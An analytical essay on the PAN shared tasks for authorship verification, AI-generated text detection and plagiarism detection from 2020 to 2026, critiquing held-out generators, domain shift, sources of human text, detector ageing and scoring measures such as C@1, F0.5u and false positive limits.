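In *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2020*, Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues (2020) announced three yearly tests of authorship verification, each harder than the last. In the first, every author and topic in the test would also appear in the training data. In the second, teams would train on the same data, but all the test authors and topics would be new. The third would be a surprise, and the organisers said only that it would put teams in the position of judges in court and demand very reliable answers.

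The first two tests used fan fiction, with about 21,000 characters per text. In 2020 ten teams submitted 13 systems, and the best averaged 0.935 over four measures. One system scored 0.963 on training data its developers had set aside but, even with familiar authors and topics, only 0.685 on the official test, below both of the organisers' simple baselines.

PAN's *Authorship Verification 2021* (2021) gives that year's winner an average of 0.9545. This figure includes a fifth measure, the Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities and was not part of the 2020 average. Without it, the two years compare as follows:

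| System | 2020, familiar authors and topics | 2021, new authors and topics |
|---|---|---|
| Boenninghoff and colleagues (winner in both years) | 0.935 | 0.957 |
| Weerasinghe and Greenstadt | 0.902 | 0.932 |
| Character-sequence baseline | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Compression baseline | 0.742 | 0.745 |

The baselines help explain why both teams improved in the second year, even though the organisers had planned a harder test. The baselines learn little more than a decision threshold from the training data, so they cannot benefit from familiar authors, and their scores hardly changed. The pairs were therefore probably about as difficult as before, and the teams had had another year to improve their systems on the same training data. Many of the new fandoms may also have closely resembled the old ones.

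The surprise of 2022 was a change of material. As Bevendorff, Chulvi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Overview of PAN 2022*, it came from a collection of writing by about 100 people aged 18 to 22. Each pair combined two of four types of text: emails, essays, text messages and business memos. Half of the writers supplied the training pairs and the other half supplied the test pairs. Seven teams took part, and all of them scored below a baseline that simply compares character sequences:

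| System | AUC | C@1 | F1 | F0.5u | Brier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-sequence baseline | 0.546 | 0.496 | 0.669 | 0.542 | 0.749 | 0.600 |
| Best entry (Najafi) | 0.598 | 0.571 | 0.576 | 0.571 | 0.618 | 0.587 |

The baseline's victory means less than it seems to, because the baseline probably rated nearly every pair just above 50%. Half of the test pairs had the same author, so always answering "same author" would give a precision of ½, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Rating every pair at about 50% would give a Brier score of 0.75. The baseline's scores were almost identical to these. Najafi's system was ahead on the other three measures, but it was hardly useful either, with an AUC of 0.598 compared with 0.987 for the 2021 winner.

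The cause of this collapse is hard to identify because the organisers changed several things at once. The text messages averaged only about 600 characters, even after the organisers joined several together, and 58% of the test pairs matched text messages with emails. The training data came from about 50 people instead of many thousands. Control pairs would have helped, for instance emails paired with other emails by the same people and cut to the length of the text messages. Poor results on these would point to short texts or too few training authors, and any further drop on mixed pairs would point to the change in text type.

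### Held-out generators in 2024 and 2025

A held-out generator is one whose texts appear only in the test data. Since a generator is a model together with its settings and prompt, organisers can create a new one by changing only the settings or prompt. PAN did this in its first AI-text competition in 2024. It withheld articles generated by Gemini Pro at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random. It also withheld articles from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with contrastive decoding, a different method of choosing the next word.

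The contrastive texts were easier to detect than any others in the competition, including those in the ordinary test. Bevendorff and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because they had used the method only with Llama 2, which was already the easiest model to detect. The training data also contained texts by two other sizes of Llama 2 and by Gemini Pro at its lower temperature. Detectors that had learned patterns in these models' text could probably recognise their output under new settings. The experiment is a useful test of whether detectors still work when a model's settings change, but it provides little evidence about new models.

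The 2025 organisers withheld OpenAI's o1 and its smaller version, o1-mini, from the training data. o1 was a good choice because some of the same researchers had found in earlier experiments that it was much harder to detect than other models when a detector had not trained on it. In the competition, however, the o1 texts were not particularly hard to detect, even for the word-frequency baseline, the same detector used in those experiments.

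Bevendorff and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the training data included texts by GPT-4.5, which may have prepared detectors for o1, and the sample of 300 o1 texts may have been too small. They call for more research.

The number of texts is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If detectors missed 5% of o1's texts, the standard error on 300 texts would be about 1.3 percentage points, which is more than precise enough to distinguish an easy generator from a very hard one. The choice of texts may matter more. Two hundred of the 300 were continuations of 19th-century novels, and fiction was among the easiest material to detect for every generator. The organisers also tested detectors on a separate set of news articles by o1, which was the fifth hardest of the 11 parts of the test. On average, detectors made more mistakes on these articles than on o1's fiction or essays.

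The models' release order is another possible explanation. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and o3-mini and GPT-4.5 in early 2025. *Team Advacheck at PAN* (Voznyuk, Gritsai and Grabovoy, 2025) lists both later models in the training data. The detectors were therefore trained on text from o1's successor, o3-mini, before they were tested on o1. In practice, a detector has to recognise text from models released after its developers have finished it.

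Newer models are not always harder to detect. In 2024, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro were slightly harder to detect than Llama 2, but GPT-2, from 2019, produced one of the more difficult sets in ELOQUENT's 2025 round. Saha and Feizi, whose collection of AI-polished texts became part of PAN's 2025 data, found that detectors misclassified texts more often when a smaller or older model had polished them. How much a generator resembles those in the training data may matter more than its quality.

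A test should include different kinds of held-out generators and report a separate score for each. One should be newer than every model in the training data but come from a company whose earlier models are in that data, since most people will move to the next version of the product they already use. Another should come from a company with no models in the training data. A model from the training data run with new settings is worth adding because it takes almost no extra work, but it should not be the only held-out generator.

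### Validation scores and hidden tests

Teams choose between versions of their detectors by testing them on validation data, which usually come from the same generators and the same kinds of text as the training data. These scores can be very misleading about unfamiliar material. Voznyuk and colleagues trained a detector to answer three questions at once: whether a text is human or machine-written, which of three genres it belongs to, and which of four model families wrote it. They hoped that the extra questions would help it to ignore accidental details. The table compares its average scores in 2025 with those of the organisers' baselines:

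| Detector | Validation data | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Voznyuk and colleagues | 0.995 | 0.924 |
| Word-frequency baseline | 0.978 | 0.922 |
| Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.863 |
| Compression baseline | 0.786 | 0.790 |

The first two detectors, which were trained on labelled examples, lost six to seven points. The organisers used the labels only to choose a threshold for Binoculars and the compression baseline, which lost almost nothing. The trained detectors still scored higher on the hidden test, but their lead over Binoculars roughly halved. The hidden test also contained disguised texts, so new generators were not the only cause of the drop.

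*Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, by David Condrey, describes a similar case, in which a detector scored 0.979 on the 2025 test and 0.891 on the 2026 test. The detector was the same both times, so the data must have made the difference. The 2026 test may have included text from newer models or new ways of disguising it, or the 2025 test may simply have been more like the training data. Detectors could still do well on the 2026 test, since the second-place entry averaged 0.974.

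PAN's public data may also have aged between the two editions. The 2026 task page lists the same validation scores for the three baselines as in 2025, to three decimal places. The entries in its sample result add up to 1,277 human and 2,312 machine texts, the same as in the 2025 validation set. Either the organisers reused the validation data or they did not update the page. If they also kept the training data, the newest models in it date from early 2025, more than a year before the 2026 deadline. The organisers promise new models in the test, and combining these with older training data is a realistic check on how detectors age. But a high validation score would then only show that a detector can recognise models from the previous year.

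### The models in PAN's 2026 plan

The 2026 plan by Bevendorff and colleagues names four generators, all for the reasoning task and all from 2025. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra had replaced three of them (Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Thinking) as their companies' leading public models. GPT-5-Thinking, the newest of the four, dates from August 2025, so it was about nine months old when the task closed in May 2026 and 16 months old by December.

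The plan lists its four generators as examples, so the organisers may have added later models. Another task in the same year seems to have used more recent ones, since *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (2026) cites GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5, all from 2026. Still, teams could use newer models than any the plan names, as Condrey did in the winning entry for identifying the source of the reasoning, which combined the judgements of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

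A benchmark can be useful without containing every new model, because people go on using older ones, particularly open models that they can run on their own computers. But readers need to know which generators a score covers, so organisers should publish the exact version of each model, the date they generated the texts, and the settings and prompts they used. A name such as "GPT-5" is not enough, because a company can change the model behind it.

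### Unfamiliar languages and kinds of text

Test texts may differ from training texts in language and length, as well as in the model that generated them. For the 2024 test, PAN asked two models to write their news articles in German, although the training data were all in English. Many detectors did poorly on these articles, and German texts of only 35 words were harder still. Detectors built on multilingual language models, such as the winning one by Tavan and Najafi, did better.

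A simple classifier by Lorenz and colleagues scored almost perfectly on the German texts, although its fixed vocabulary came from English training data. The organisers suggest that it had learned to recognise human writing rather than machine writing. But only the machine articles were in German, and each was paired with an English article by a human, so a detector could pick the human text by choosing the one with more familiar words. The same detector might fail completely on a German article by a journalist. To test a new language properly, organisers need both human and machine texts in it.

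PAN's 2025 competition on mixed authorship changed the generators and the mix of text types at the same time. Teams trained on texts by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The test added newer models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and put more weight on student essays and peer reviews. The organisers' baseline, a trained RoBERTa model, sorted texts into six kinds of human and AI collaboration. Its macro-recall, the average share of texts it classified correctly in each category, fell from 68.7% on the development data to 48.3% on the test. The best entry reached 64.5% on the test.

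New models and new kinds of text do not explain the whole fall. The baseline classified about 57% of all texts correctly in both sets. The two measures differ because the categories had very different sizes. For instance, the development data contained 225 texts that mixed human and machine passages throughout, while the test data contained 12,500. When a category is that small in one set, a few texts can change the macro-recall considerably. Organisers who want to measure the effect of new generators should keep category proportions the same across sets.

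Condrey's results on AI-written reasoning are a clearer case of domain shift. The training data was all mathematics, while 84% of the test data came from other fields, mostly business. One classifier scored 0.97 on validation data and 0.69 on the test. Some of its strongest clues were absent from the test texts. For example, 93.6% of the training texts contained a "Final Answer" heading, which is typical of DeepSeek-R1, but none of the test texts did. Condrey removed five clues of this kind and added seven measures of vocabulary, such as the share of words that occur only once. The new measures raised the validation score by 0.172 but the test score by only 0.009, even though they could be calculated for every test text.

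So a clue can be present in new material without being much use there. In the safety part of the task, the model with the highest validation score fell from 0.834 on validation data to 0.448 on the test, behind a simple word-frequency classifier with 0.500. Condrey writes that this model had the lowest test score, but two other methods in the same table did worse.

Condrey recommends that organisers who plan to change the domain between training and test give teams some development data that reflect the change. If the training texts are about mathematics, for example, the organisers can release a few hundred labelled texts about law for development and test on texts about business. Teams could then find out which clues disappear outside mathematics without learning anything about the test.

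### The supply of human texts

Domain shift can also cause detectors to flag human writing as AI-generated. PAN's training data consisted of essays, news and fiction, while ELOQUENT's 22 human texts in 2025 included scam letters, an 1879 chapter on baths and a Nobel Prize speech. Most detectors flagged two of the 22, an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models.

The treaty was a false alarm, since no language model could have written it in 1992. Detectors may have reacted to its formal, repetitive legal language, which was very different from their training data. The introduction, a magazine article from 2025, is a less clear case. The organisers say they took their human texts either from websites with documented versions from before 2020 or directly from the authors. An article from 2025 must have come directly from its author, whose word does not prove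 that no chatbot helped. If one did, the detectors may have been partly right.

To avoid such doubts, PAN has relied almost entirely on old texts. It used news articles from 2021, essays from two older studies, and 19th-century fiction, which made up 7,300 of the 9,101 human training texts (80%) in 2025. These texts are safe to label as human, but a detector trained on them learns what human writing looks like mostly from Victorian prose.

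Models may also have memorised famous novels. The organisers asked the models to continue passages from novels without copying the originals, but o1-mini reproduced two paragraphs of Charlotte Brontë's *The Professor* before adding anything new. The organisers considered the amount of copying acceptable, but they could find and remove such cases by searching for long passages that match the original novel.

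The supply of text from before 2022 cannot grow, and it becomes less useful as its subjects and vocabulary become dated. People may also begin to write more like the chatbots they use every day. If they do, a detector could wrongly flag 1% of news articles from 2021 but a much larger share of those written without AI in 2026. A benchmark with only old human texts would not reveal this increase in errors.

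Organisers can still find reliable human text in several places:

- Unpublished writing from before 2022, such as student essays in university archives. Its age makes the label safe, and language models are unlikely to have trained on it. Organisers need permission to use it and should keep it sealed.
- New texts written under supervision. These are the best evidence about how people write now, but they are expensive, and people may write differently when somebody is watching.
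- Recent texts with a record of how the author wrote them, such as saved drafts or keystrokes. Such records make human authorship more likely but do not prove it, and Condrey mentions attacks that forge the timing of keystrokes.
- Texts from trusted contributors. The organisers of the 2025 competition on mixed authorship collected 378 human texts, including emails, peer reviews and reports, partly from their own work. The labels are only as reliable as the contributors' memories, and the writers are not typical of the public.

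Organisers should record when each human text was written and how they know a human wrote it, and report the false positive rate separately for older and newer texts. With 500 texts in each group, a rise from 2% to 5% would be about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Recent web texts with no evidence of authorship should not count as human in the scores.

### Measuring how detectors age

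Two benchmarks from 2025 focus on how generators change over time. EvoBench tests text detectors on successive versions of language models from the same families. AI-GenBench, which covers images, orders generators by release date, trains detectors on the earlier ones and tests them on later ones. An organiser can likewise test detectors on successive generators to decide how often a benchmark needs new data.

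Suppose an organiser trains the same type of detector four times. Each version learns from all the generators released up to its cut-off date, and the organiser tests every version on generators from four half-years. The invented figures below give the percentage of machine texts that each version misses when its threshold is set to flag 1% of human texts by mistake:

| Training cut-off | Generators from January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–December 2026 |
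|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 20 |
| December 2025 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 15 |
| June 2026 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The first row alone makes ageing look worse than it is, because texts by later generators are also harder to detect. The June 2025 version misses 4% of texts by generators from its own period and 16% of texts by generators from a year later, a difference of 12 points. But the June 2026 version, which was trained on those later generators, still misses 8% of their texts, so four of the 12 points are due to the texts being harder to detect.

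To measure ageing alone, the organiser should compare figures in the same column. The reference point is the version whose cut-off falls at the end of that column's half-year, because it has trained on those generators and on nothing newer. The extra misses of the older versions are:

| Age of the training data | Extra misses, in percentage points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year older | 7 − 4 = 3; 12 − 8 = 4; 10 − 5 = 5 | 4 |
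| One year older | 16 − 8 = 8; 15 − 5 = 10 | 9 |
| A year and a half older | 20 − 5 = 15 | 15 |

The lower left part of the first table also shows how newer detector versions do on older generators. The miss rate for the oldest generators rises only from 4% to 5%. A much larger rise would mean that detectors were getting worse at recognising old generators as they were trained on new ones, and that the training data needed more texts from the old ones.

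Figures like these are only reliable if each period includes several generators. Suppose the miss rates for individual generators have a standard deviation of six points. An average over four generators then has a standard error of three points, no matter how many texts each one contributes, and an average over eight has a standard error of about two. Collecting 250 texts from each of four generators is therefore better than collecting 1,000 from one. The generators should also get the same prompts in every period, because otherwise a change in subject or length could look like ageing.

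### A refresh schedule

The next step is to decide how much ageing is acceptable. If the limit is five extra percentage points, the invented figures reach it after about seven months, assuming the average rises steadily from four points at six months to nine at 12 months.

The organiser also has to allow for preparation time. Suppose a detector's training data may be at most seven months old, and it takes three months to generate and check the texts and train the detector. The data are then already three months old when the detector is released, so its replacement has to be ready four months later. Because the replacement also takes three months to prepare, its cut-off date must come four months after the previous one. In general, the interval between cut-off dates is the acceptable age minus the preparation time. Reducing the preparation from three months to one would extend the interval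 from four months to six, which saves a good deal of work over several years.

PAN's calendar would be too slow by this standard, since even training texts generated on the day of release would be almost eight months old by the conference. A yearly competition can't easily release new training data every four months, but it can keep its test up to date. If teams submit software, the organisers can generate the test texts after the submission deadline, using models that came out in the meantime. Teams cannot have trained their detectors on text from these models, so the results show how the detectors perform on newer generators.

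For a benchmark that stays open all year, the invented figures lead to the following schedule:

1. When a widely used company releases a major model, generate 250 texts with the standard prompts and run the baseline detectors on them within two weeks. If they miss far more texts than usual, bring the next update forward.
2. Every four months, add texts by the latest generators to the training data. Keep some texts from older generators that people still use. Generate more than necessary while a commercial model is available, because the company may withdraw it.
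3. After each deadline for submissions, build the hidden test from at least four generators released since the training cut-off. At least one of them should come from a company that does not appear in the training data.
4. Once a year, add a kind of text or a language that the training data do not contain, with both human and machine examples. Change the generators and the kind of text separately for part of the test, so that the scores show which of them caused a drop.
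5. Also once a year, add about 500 new human texts with good evidence of who wrote them, and calculate the ageing table again.

The new table may change the update schedule. If a year of ageing adds only three points, one update a year is enough. If half a year adds ten points, retraining may never keep up, and the organiser should tell users how old a detector's training data can be before its results become unreliable.

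## Scoring detectors so that the ranking means something

Even with sound, secret and up-to-date test data, organisers have to turn thousands of answers into a ranking. PAN's organisers score AI-text detectors on five measures they had already used for authorship verification. A detector's rank depends on the measures, how the organisers average them, and how many human texts each part of the test contains. In 2025, one detector labelled every human text as AI and still finished above a well-known baseline.

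### The measures and what they reward

In these formulas, *n* is the number of texts and *s* is the detector's score for a text. The true label *y* is 1 for a machine text and 0 for a human one. *TP* is the number of machine texts the detector flags, *FP* the number of human texts it flags, and *FN* the number of machine texts it labels human. The detector classifies *c* texts correctly and leaves *u* texts unanswered by scoring them exactly 0.5.

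| Measure | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | Share of all human–machine pairs in which the machine text has the higher score (a tie counts half) | Putting the texts in the right order |
| Brier, as PAN reports it | 1 − (1/*n*) Σ (*s* − *y*)² | Scores close to the truth, with few confident mistakes |
| C@1 | (*c* + *u* × *c*/*n*) / *n* | Right answers, and declining instead of guessing |
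| F1 | 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*) | Finding machine texts without flagging human ones |
| F0.5u | 1.25*TP* / (1.25*TP* + 0.25(*FN* + *u*) + *FP*) | The same, with more weight on avoiding false alarms |
| Plagdet | F1 / log₂(1 + granularity) | Finding copied passages and reporting each one once |

ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a detector that gives every human text 0.8 and every machine text 0.9 gets a perfect 1, even though it would label every text as machine-written at PAN's threshold of 0.5. The Brier score does depend on the actual values. In PAN's version, where higher is better, a detector that always answers 0.5 gets 0.75, so any detector with a lower score does worse than one that gives no information about the text.

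Suppose a detector gets 70 of 100 texts right and ten wrong, and declines to answer on 20. Its C@1 score is (70 + 20 × 0.70) / 100 = 0.84. If it had tossed a coin for the 20 texts, it would have had about 80 right answers and a score of 0.80. The credit for each unanswered text is the share of right answers among all 100 texts, not just the 80 it answered. PAN's task page describes the credit as "the average accuracy of the remaining cases", which would give 0.875 if taken literally. A detector could exploit that version by answering only the text it was surest of. If that answer was right, it would score 1, compared with 0.02 under the formula in the table.

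F1 and F0.5u don't count the human texts that a detector correctly labels as human, so both tend to rise when a test contains a larger share of machine texts, even if the detector is no better. In F0.5u, one false alarm adds as much to the denominator as four misses, and an unanswered text counts as a miss even if a human wrote it.

### Measures for copied passages and their sources

Plagdet penalises a detector for reporting one copied passage in several pieces. A detector with an F1 of 0.8 and two reports per passage (a granularity of 2) scores 0.8 / log₂ 3, or about 0.50.

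This penalty can reverse a ranking. Greiner-Petter and colleagues ran the 2025 plagiarism detectors on PAN's data from 2012. Linq, a baseline that compares the meaning of paragraphs, found 45% of the copied text with a precision of 71%, which gives an F1 of about 0.55. A word-matching baseline from 2012 had an F1 of about 0.52. But Linq reported each passage eight times on average, which lowered its plagdet score to 0.17, while the word-matching baseline reported each passage 2.4 times and scored 0.29. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Linq, because the organisers had set it up for the 2025 data, in which whole paragraphs were copied. On that data, it reported each passage only 1.15 times.

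These percentages are calculated over characters, so long passages carry more weight. When every case counts equally, Linq's precision on the 2012 data falls from 71% to 44%. The organisers calculated plagdet, precision and recall both ways and averaged all six figures into a final score, which counts precision twice because plagdet already includes it. One submission found only a tenth of the copied text, but its precision of about 98% lifted its average to 0.38, almost level with Linq's 0.39.

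In 2026 the plagiarism task changed to finding the source papers of a machine-written article among 100,000 candidates. Each detector returned a ranked list, which the organisers scored with three measures from search engine research. Recall at 10 is the share of the true sources that appear in the first ten results. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, across articles, of 1 divided by the position of the first true source. For nDCG, a true source with weight *r* at position *i* earns (2^*r* − 1) / log₂(*i* + 1) points, and the total is divided by the highest possible total.

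The weights strongly affect nDCG. The generator merged its sources one after another, so the last one usually left the most traces and got the highest weight. For an article with four sources, the weights are 3, 2, 1 and 1. A detector that ranks the most important source first and finds none of the others has an nDCG of 7 / 9.82 = 0.71 and a perfect reciprocal rank, but a recall of only 0.25. Somebody checking a paper for plagiarism therefore needs to know the recall as well as the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* reports an MRR of 0.976 for the winning entry, but a recall at 10 of 0.854.

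### Seventy variants and a deduction for instability

In 2024 Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tested every detector on 70 variants of the data, including shortened, translated and disguised texts. They weighted the variants equally, regardless of size, because they considered each one equally important. They then subtracted half the standard deviation across variants from each detector's average. If two detectors both average 0.90, one that scores 0.90 on every variant keeps its 0.90, while one that scores 1.00 on half of them and 0.80 on the other half ends up with 0.85. The organisers wanted to favour detectors that cope with changes to the text, even if their average is slightly lower.

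This is a reasonable aim, since users rarely know what kind of text will come next. But the deduction can also lower a detector's final score when the detector improves. If a detector scores 0.80 on all 70 variants and its developers raise one of these scores to 1.00, the average rises to 0.803, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.024, so the final score falls to 0.791. Reporting the average of a detector's ten lowest scores would also reveal instability, and that average cannot fall when the detector improves.

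The harder variants changed the ranking, moving one detector from 2nd place on the main test to 14th overall and another from 9th to 3rd. Kendall's rank correlation between the main-test ranking and the final one was 0.661. This correlation is 1 if all pairs of systems are in the same order and −1 if all are reversed, so 0.661 means about one pair in six switched order. Both rankings include the deduction, so comparing them does not show how much the deduction affected the ranking.

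Because all variants had equal weight, the organisers' choice of variants also determined what counted most. Nineteen of the 70 variants consisted of 35-word texts, so these texts made up 27% of the average. This partly explains the fall to 14th place, because that detector crashed on the short texts and the organisers replaced its missing scores with the average score of the other systems. Scoring each crash as zero would have lowered its rank further. Organisers should announce how they will score crashes before the deadline, because the rule can move a good detector by many places.

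### A detector that flagged every text

In 2025 the organisers used 11 parts instead of 70 variants and took a plain average. The entry by Huang and colleagues had a false positive rate of 1.000, meaning that it flagged every human text. It averaged 0.870. The Binoculars baseline, which flagged 26.3% of the human texts and missed 17.3% of the machine texts, averaged 0.863. The table uses the text counts given by Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues to work out how accurate a detector would be if it always answered "machine":

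| Part of the 2025 test | Human texts | Machine texts | Accuracy of always answering "machine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19th-century fiction | 957 | 880 | 0.48 |
| News | 272 | 273 | 0.50 |
| Essays, Brennan-Greenstadt collection | 140 | 559 | 0.80 |
| Essays, Riddell-Juola collection | 128 | 504 | 0.80 |
| Disguised essays, Brennan-Greenstadt | 45 | 300 | 0.87 |
| ELOQUENT | 22 | 285 | 0.93 |
| Disguised essays, Riddell-Juola | 27 | 600 | 0.96 |
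| Four parts with machine texts only | 0 | all | 1.00 each |

The average over the 11 parts is 0.848, exactly the C@1 of Huang's entry. The same calculation reproduces its F1 of 0.906 and F0.5u of 0.869. Four parts contained no human texts, so no detector could produce a false positive there, and the organisers set precision to 1 for those parts. Three more consisted almost entirely of machine texts. Only fiction and news were balanced.

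A program that gave every text a score of 1 without reading it would have averaged about 0.83, more than the compression baseline (0.790) and one of the submitted detectors (0.751). A program that never flagged anything would have had an F1 of 0 and a C@1 of 0.15. Although F0.5u puts extra weight on false alarms, the test's mix of human and machine texts meant that missing machine texts lowered a detector's score far more than wrongly flagging human ones.

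Huang's entry was better than a constant answer, however. Its ROC-AUC was 0.864, so it usually scored machine texts higher than human ones. But it scored all the human texts above 0.5 too. A higher threshold might have made it a useful detector.

The opposite mistake can be just as expensive. For the 2026 competition, Condrey submitted several combinations of the same trained classifiers, as described in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*. Two of them put the texts in order almost equally well:

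| Measure | First configuration (large-rank) | Second configuration (brown-velocity) |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.891 | 0.880 |
| Brier | 0.891 | 0.519 |
| C@1 | 0.853 | 0.475 |
| F1 | 0.902 | 0.463 |
| F0.5u | 0.899 | 0.678 |
| Mean | 0.887 | 0.603 |

The second configuration's F0.5u is much higher than its F1, which suggests that most of its flags were right but that it missed most of the machine texts. Its Brier score is also far below the 0.75 of a detector that always answers 0.5. Condrey interprets this as optimisation for a single decision boundary, with worse calibration as a result. But a well-placed boundary would have produced a good C@1, so the boundary was probably wrong. Readers cannot tell from the mean alone whether a detector is unable to recognise AI text or has a misplaced boundary, which its developers could fix by changing one number.

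### How many flags are correct

Whether a flag is likely to be right also depends on how common AI text is. If a share *p* of all texts is machine-written, then

share of correct flags = *p* × recall / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate)

where recall is the share of machine texts the detector finds. Macko's winning detector in 2025 had a false positive rate of 0.006 and missed 0.018 of the machine texts. Among 10,000 texts of which 100 are machine-written, it would flag about 98 of the machine texts and 59 of the 9,900 human ones. About 62% of its flags would be correct, and the other 38% would be false accusations.

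The next table applies the formula to several detectors from 2025:

| Detector | Rank | Mean score | False positive rate | Machine texts missed | Correct flags if 50% is AI text | If 10% is | If 1% is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macko | 1 | 0.989 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 99% | 95% | 62% |
| Liu | 3 | 0.928 | 0.5% | 12.0% | 99% | 95% | 64% |
| Seeliger | 4 | 0.925 | 8.2% | 10.3% | 92% | 55% | 10% |
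| Teja | 11 | 0.914 | 0.5% | 12.9% | 99% | 95% | 64% |
| Huang | 21 | 0.870 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Binoculars | baseline | 0.863 | 26.3% | 17.3% | 76% | 26% | 3% |

Liu's and Seeliger's detectors ranked next to each other, with scores only 0.003 apart. But in a school where a chatbot wrote 1% of essays, nearly two-thirds of Liu's flags would be correct, compared with only a tenth of Seeliger's. Teja's detector ranked seven places below Seeliger's but would be a much safer choice for that school. The differences between the three would matter far less if half the texts were machine-written.

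The winner's 62% is uncertain. The test contained 1,591 human texts, so a rate of 0.6% corresponds to nine or ten false alarms. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.2% to 1%, which would put the share of correct flags anywhere from about 83% down to 50%. The uncertainty is greater if the organisers averaged the rate over the seven parts with human texts, as they did for the ranking. A single false alarm among ELOQUENT's 22 human texts would then produce a rate of 0.6%.

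### Mistakes in the organisers' own scoring

The first scores from the 2025 AI-text competition were too low for every system. Bevendorff and colleagues traced this to an error in calculating the results on the ELOQUENT texts, then corrected the scores in their detailed overview and explained the change in a footnote. The leaderboard on PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* page has the same corrected figures, but the wrong ones had already appeared in a draft and apparently in *Overview of PAN 2025*, the summary of all that year's tasks (Bevendorff, 2026). The detailed overview and the leaderboard are therefore the right sources for comparing a new detector with the 2025 results.

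An error in one part can do this much damage because the parts are weighted equally. ELOQUENT's texts made up about 6% of the test but an eleventh of the score. If a bug lowers a detector's result on such a part by 0.5, its final score drops by 0.045, more than the gap between second and nineteenth place.

In the 2025 competition on mixed human and AI authorship, the organisers had removed 655 texts from the test, which left gaps in the numbering, and four teams submitted answer files whose numbers did not match. One of them scored 32.9% and officially came 18th, although its corrected score of 60.6% would have put it third. For fairness, the organisers based the official ranking on the files as submitted and published the corrected scores beside it. PAN had supplied a program for checking the format, and it would be useful for such a program to also reject any file whose numbers differ from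 those in the test.

After the results of the 2026 plagiarism task appeared, Ziqian Zhang reported invalid queries in the second of its two test data sets, and the organisers published a corrected paper with new results. The main data set was unaffected. Organisers can catch some of these errors before publication by scoring three artificial answer files. A file with all the right answers should get 1 on every measure, a file with "machine" for every text should get an accuracy equal to the share of machine texts, and a file with 0.5 for every text should get a Brier score of 0.75.

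### One ranking number or a fixed limit on false alarms

A single score is useful because people want to know which detector did best, and fixing its formula in advance prevents organisers from choosing a measure after seeing the results. Combining several measures also makes it harder to win by tuning for one of them. Most of PAN's measures use a threshold of 0.5, so the average tests whether a detector works as delivered. This matters to a teacher who has no labelled texts for adjusting it.

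Three of PAN's five measures, C@1, F1 and F0.5u, depend on the same yes-or-no decisions, so a badly placed threshold lowers a detector's score on all three. None of the five isolates false positives. PAN reports the false positive rate beside the ranking but does not use it to rank detectors.

A ranking can also suggest differences that may not exist. In 2025 the systems in fifth to ninth place scored between 0.922 and 0.924. The overview counts eight submissions that beat the word-frequency baseline, but the eighth matches the baseline in every column, so it was probably the baseline under another name.

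The alternative is to fix a false positive rate, such as 1%, and compare how many machine texts each detector finds without exceeding it. ROC-AUC is no substitute, because detectors with the same ROC-AUC can perform very differently at that limit. Suppose one detector scores 5% of the human texts above every machine text and the other 95% below every machine text. Its ROC-AUC is 0.95, but at a limit of 1% it finds no machine texts. A second detector scores 90% of the machine texts above every human text and mixes the remaining 10% evenly among the human ones. Its ROC-AUC is also 0.95, but at the same limit it finds about 90% of the machine texts.

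Researchers score AI-text detectors in different ways. The competition on the RAID benchmark reported how many machine texts a detector finds when it wrongly flags 5% of human texts. Binoculars originally used a threshold with a low false positive rate, but PAN chose one for high accuracy, which may partly explain the baseline's many false alarms in 2025. PAN's competition on mixed authorship used macro-recall, which gives every category equal weight. With only two categories, human and machine, Huang's entry would have scored 0.5 by this measure, the same as guessing.

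A fixed limit is useful only if it suits the intended use. If 1% of texts are machine-written, a detector that finds 99% of them at a false positive rate of 5% is correct in only one flag out of six. To make 90% of flags correct, even a detector as sensitive as Macko's would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of human text. A detector that raises no false alarms on 3,000 human texts could still have a true rate of 0.1%. The 1,591 human texts of 2025 are enough for a realistic limit of 1%, but too few for 0.1%.

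Organisers must also choose which human texts to use for setting the threshold. If they use the ones in the test, every detector meets the false positive limit and the comparison shows only how well each one orders the texts. If they use separate texts, a detector's false positive rate in the test may exceed the limit, as it may when users apply the detector to unfamiliar material. Separate texts are therefore the better basis for a ranking, provided that the organisers also publish the actual false positive rate.

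A benchmark can admit only detectors whose false positive rate is at most 1% and rank them by the share of machine texts they find. By the published 2025 rates, only three of the 24 systems would have qualified. Macko's would have ranked first, Liu's second and Teja's third, up from 11th. The other teams did not know of such a limit, and many could probably have met it by raising their thresholds. The benchmark can keep the average over all five measures in a separate column so that readers can compare it with earlier years.

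### A minimum results table

Organisers should publish the following figures for every detector and for three simple baselines: one that always answers "machine", one that always answers "human", and one that uses only the length of the text.

| Figure | How to calculate it | Problem it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Human and machine texts in each part | Count them, and leave machine-only parts out of any average that includes precision | High scores for flagging everything |
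| ROC-AUC | For each part with both kinds of text | Texts in the wrong order, which no threshold can repair |
| False positive rate and share of machine texts missed | At the detector's own threshold, for each part | A badly placed threshold, or trouble with one kind of text |
| Machine texts found at a limit of 1% | Set the threshold on separate human texts, and give the actual false positive rate in the test | Too many false alarms for practical use |
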